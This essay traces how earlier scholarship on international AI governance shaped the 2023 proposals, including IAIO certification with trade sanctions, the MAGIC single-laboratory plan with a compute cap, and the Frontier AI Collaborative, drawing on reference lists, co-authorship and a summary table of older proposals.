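Suppose a German carmaker buys its driving software from a developer in an uncertified country. Certified countries would refuse the cars, so the carmaker would have to change suppliers or lose many customers. The developer would then have a reason to ask its own government for stricter rules.

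Sanctions often fail because each country wants others to bear the burden. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that lets in sanctioned goods risks losing its own certificate. States would then have to act together to abandon the sanctions, and any state that wanted to keep them would only have to go on obeying its own law.

The scheme is modelled on three existing bodies: ICAO for aviation, the International Maritime Organization for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Ho and colleagues had already pointed out that states ban flights from countries without ICAO certification, and suggested similar limits on imported AI.

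Foreign inspectors would mostly examine laws and regulators, so companies would not have to show them their models. A country that lacked skilled regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. This approach answers a criticism of the "IAEA for AI" that *International AI Institutions* attributes to Stewart. He argued that inspectors cannot safeguard AI as they do nuclear material, and that the IAEA's missions to assess whether a country is ready to regulate a nuclear programme are a better precedent.

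The plan has gaps. A carmaker that used an uncertified AI system to design an engine could export the engine without any visible trace of the system. The plan excludes military AI because Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and arms control to be slow. Market access gives little leverage over a country as large as the United States or China if it decides to stay out.

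Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The summit at Bletchley Park that November commissioned a scientific report instead.

### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international facility to develop advanced AI and a ban on developing it anywhere else. They argued that checking finished systems was not enough, because a system might become dangerous during training.

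States would enforce the ban by requiring cloud companies, which rent computers to most AI developers, to block any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. By Shavit's figures, GPT-3 took about a third of that in 2020, and Google's PaLM had already taken 2.6 times the limit in 2022. States would later need a directory of advanced chips, as well as export controls against countries that refused to join.

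Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would attempt something more powerful only if they succeeded. Their computers would not be connected to the internet, and researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. All member states would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expected to begin with scientific discoveries such as medical treatments.

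Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve, and that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They also acknowledged that methods for getting more ability out of small models could make large ones more dangerous, so the facility would have to vet its research even before sharing it with member states. They did not discuss whether governments would accept the ban.

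In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) presented MAGIC together with a global cap on computing power. A TIME article described MAGIC as a possible "CERN for AI".

### What the reference list shows

Ho and colleagues list 51 references, of which 25 are dated 2023. For each of their four bodies they cite other people who had proposed something similar:

- For the Commission, they cite Miailhe's 2018 article on an intergovernmental panel and a March 2023 article by Martin Rees and two co-authors, who wanted the G20 to set one up.
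- For the Governance Organization, they cite OpenAI, the Elders, Chowdhury, Marcus and Reuel, and Guterres, all from 2023.
- For the Collaborative, they cite three publications from 2023 and the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body. They also name the Atomic Development Authority as a model, citing Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan.
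- For the Safety Project, they cite an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and an article in Politico calling for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

More strikingly, the list leaves out every inspection agency proposed between 2013 and 2021, from Wilson's to Chesterman's. It also leaves out Erdélyi and Goldsmith, Kemp and colleagues, and the papers in which Cihon and colleagues asked whether one central body would govern AI better than many. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Dafoe's research agenda and the Windfall Clause are missing too.

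But a missing citation does not prove that the authors were unaware of a work. The Collaborative could offer AI technology to states that accept limits, a bargain very similar to the one Stafford and Trager had modelled a year earlier. Ho and colleagues do not cite that paper, even though Trager co-wrote both. Theirs was a short policy paper, so its reference list probably understates what they knew.

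### People who wrote on both sides of 2023

Ho and colleagues' paper had eleven authors, three of whom had worked on the subject before. Allan Dafoe had written the 2018 agenda and the Baruch Plan study at Oxford, and had moved to Google DeepMind by 2023. Miles Brundage of OpenAI had led the 2020 paper on how to check developers' claims. Robert Trager went on to lead the report on certification. His co-authors on that report included Lewis Ho and Allison Carnegie, who had worked on the July paper, and Reuel, who had worked on the Economist article.

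Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the certification report, had warned in 2018 against describing AI development as a race. Rees had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The older research therefore reached the new proposals mostly through a few people.

The Baruch Plan study reached a wider audience. Marginal Revolution recommended it to general readers in 2023, and the campaign site *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* presents it, along with Bostrom's 2014 book, as a case for applying the plan to AI. The site also says that the investor Ian Hogarth called for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2018, though its statement is the only evidence for this. If he did, he connects the idea to government, because in 2023 he became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce.

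### Ideas that people seem to have had twice

Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already used the acronym IAIO in 2018, but for an informal forum without trade bans. The shared name looks like a coincidence, since few other names would suit such a body.

The acronym IAIA has had even more meanings. It has stood for Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency, Horowitz and Scharre's International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, and an International Agency for Artificial Intelligence that Oliver Guest proposed for verifying limits on training.

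MAGIC's monopoly is probably the clearest case of a 2023 proposal resembling an earlier idea. In 2014 Bostrom considered an isolated, highly secure international project, and in 2015 Dewey considered one with a monopoly on hazardous AI. *International AI Institutions* describes Dewey's project and MAGIC one after the other. Hausenloy and colleagues, however, explain MAGIC's design by comparing it to CERN, to ITER (an international fusion reactor in France) and to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

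### Forty-nine proposals, old and new

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who wrote *International AI Institutions*, also link the two periods. Maas had co-written the 2020 papers on centralisation, and Villalobos co-wrote the certification report. Their review came out in September 2023, so it could not have influenced the proposals made between April and August. At least twenty of the forty-nine proposals it covers date from before 2023.

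| Model | Older than 2023, at least | Who proposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | 3 | France and Canada; Miailhe; Kemp and colleagues |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | 2 | Erdélyi and Goldsmith; the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
| Coordination of policy | 1 | Kemp and colleagues |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | 5 | Wilson; Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy; Nindler; Whitfield; Chesterman |
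| Stabilisation and emergency response | 1 | Eleonore Pauwels |
| International joint research | 6 | Dewey; Slusallek; Fischer and Wenger; Kemp and colleagues; Zhang and others at Stanford; Stix |
| Distribution of benefits or access | 2 | Stafford and Trager; the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |

These figures are minimums because they leave out confidence-building measures, which need no new institution, and proposals whose dates are uncertain. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's treaty appears under two models in the review but only once in the table.

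More than half of the older proposals are for enforcement or joint research, the models with the most famous precedents. Unlike the rest, the two from the US commission were meant to unite democracies against China's influence over technology. The only older proposal for emergencies is Pauwels's Global Foresight Observatory, which would help countries prepare for the effects of new technology. The review does not describe the Windfall Clause, which is a contract and would not need an international institution.

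### What passed from the early work to the new proposals

| Earlier idea | Proposal of 2023 | Evidence of a link | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel modelled on the IPCC (Miailhe) | Commission on Frontier AI | Ho and colleagues cite Miailhe | A focus on the most advanced AI |
| Lessons from the Baruch Plan (Zaidi and Dafoe) | Frontier AI Collaborative | A citation, and Dafoe as an author of both | A partnership between governments and AI companies |
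| Technology in return for restraint (Stafford and Trager) | Frontier AI Collaborative | Trager as an author of both, but no citation | A shared body provides the technology, not a rival state |
| Measuring computing power to check claims (Brundage and co-authors) | Monitoring of large data centres | Brundage as an author of both, but no citation | Detecting large training runs that states want to control |
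| An inspection agency (Wilson, Nindler, Chesterman) | OpenAI's authority; Advanced AI Governance Organization | None in Ho and colleagues' references | Thresholds of computing power, with frontier companies as the main subject |
| A central AI organisation (Erdélyi and Goldsmith) | IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | The same acronym | Trade sanctions |
| A CERN for AI (Marcus) | AI Safety Project | Ho and colleagues cite CERN itself, not Marcus's article | Safety research only |
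| A joint project with a monopoly (Dewey) | MAGIC | Resemblance | A ban enforced through cloud companies and chips |

The new elements in the 2023 proposals mostly came from changes in the industry. Before 2020 nobody knew that the most capable systems would need so many chips, so a threshold of computing power would have seemed an odd way to define dangerous AI. By 2023 a few companies were training the leading models, so regulators could name the firms they wanted to supervise. Trade sanctions were an exception. States had used them to enforce aviation rules for decades, and any of the earlier designs for an agency could have included them.

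### Did the scholarship matter?

A sceptic could say that the proposals of 2023 owed little to the earlier research. On this view, ChatGPT made politicians pay attention, companies wanted rules they could accept, and everyone turned to the same well-known institutions. One slide in Maas's *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) reads "Pick your institution".

Ho and colleagues cite only statements from 2023 for their Governance Organization. Hausenloy and colleagues illustrate the growing support for global bodies with Guterres, Nadella, Altman, Hogarth and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, none of whom is a scholar of international institutions. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed no research to make the IAEA analogy in OpenAI's post, and they ran the company that had started the excitement.

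Five of the July paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one as a contractor, and the certification report had two from Microsoft. Howard, a critic cited in the review, argues that central control over the most capable models would mainly help the laboratories that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal from them. That is a fair worry about a licensing system that the leading companies help to design, but it applies less to MAGIC, which would have stopped those companies from training their next models.

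But company influence is hard to separate from scholarship, because companies had hired the scholars. Dafoe had been asking since 2018 what could persuade great powers to give up control of AI, well before he wrote about it as an employee of Google DeepMind. Ho and colleagues also thank the participants of two seminars, in September 2022 and June 2023, at which "early work was discussed". The first was more than two months before ChatGPT's release, so some of these people were probably already working on international governance when the public became interested.

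The release of ChatGPT best explains the timing of the proposals and the attention they got. Ho and colleagues might have published a similar paper without it, but few governments would have read that paper. If the earlier research had not existed, OpenAI would probably still have asked for an IAEA for superintelligence, but the July and August papers would have been much weaker. Their most useful parts, such as the comparison of kinds of monitoring and the discussion of what would make states join, depend on years of work on treaties and verification.

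Much of the detailed work had no visible effect, however. Cihon and colleagues had examined whether to create one body or many, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith had weighed how binding its rules should be. A government would face these questions after deciding that it wanted an AI agency, but few of the 2023 proposals addressed them. Most were still attempts to persuade governments that they needed an agency.

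Governments first set up a different kind of body, the national AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as perhaps the first model of AI governance that several governments adopted in a similar form. Britain's institute, which grew out of the taskforce that Hogarth chaired, received £100 million in funding until 2030. These institutes test AI models and do research, and they planned to meet as an international network for the first time in November 2024. None of the review's seven models describes a network of national institutes.
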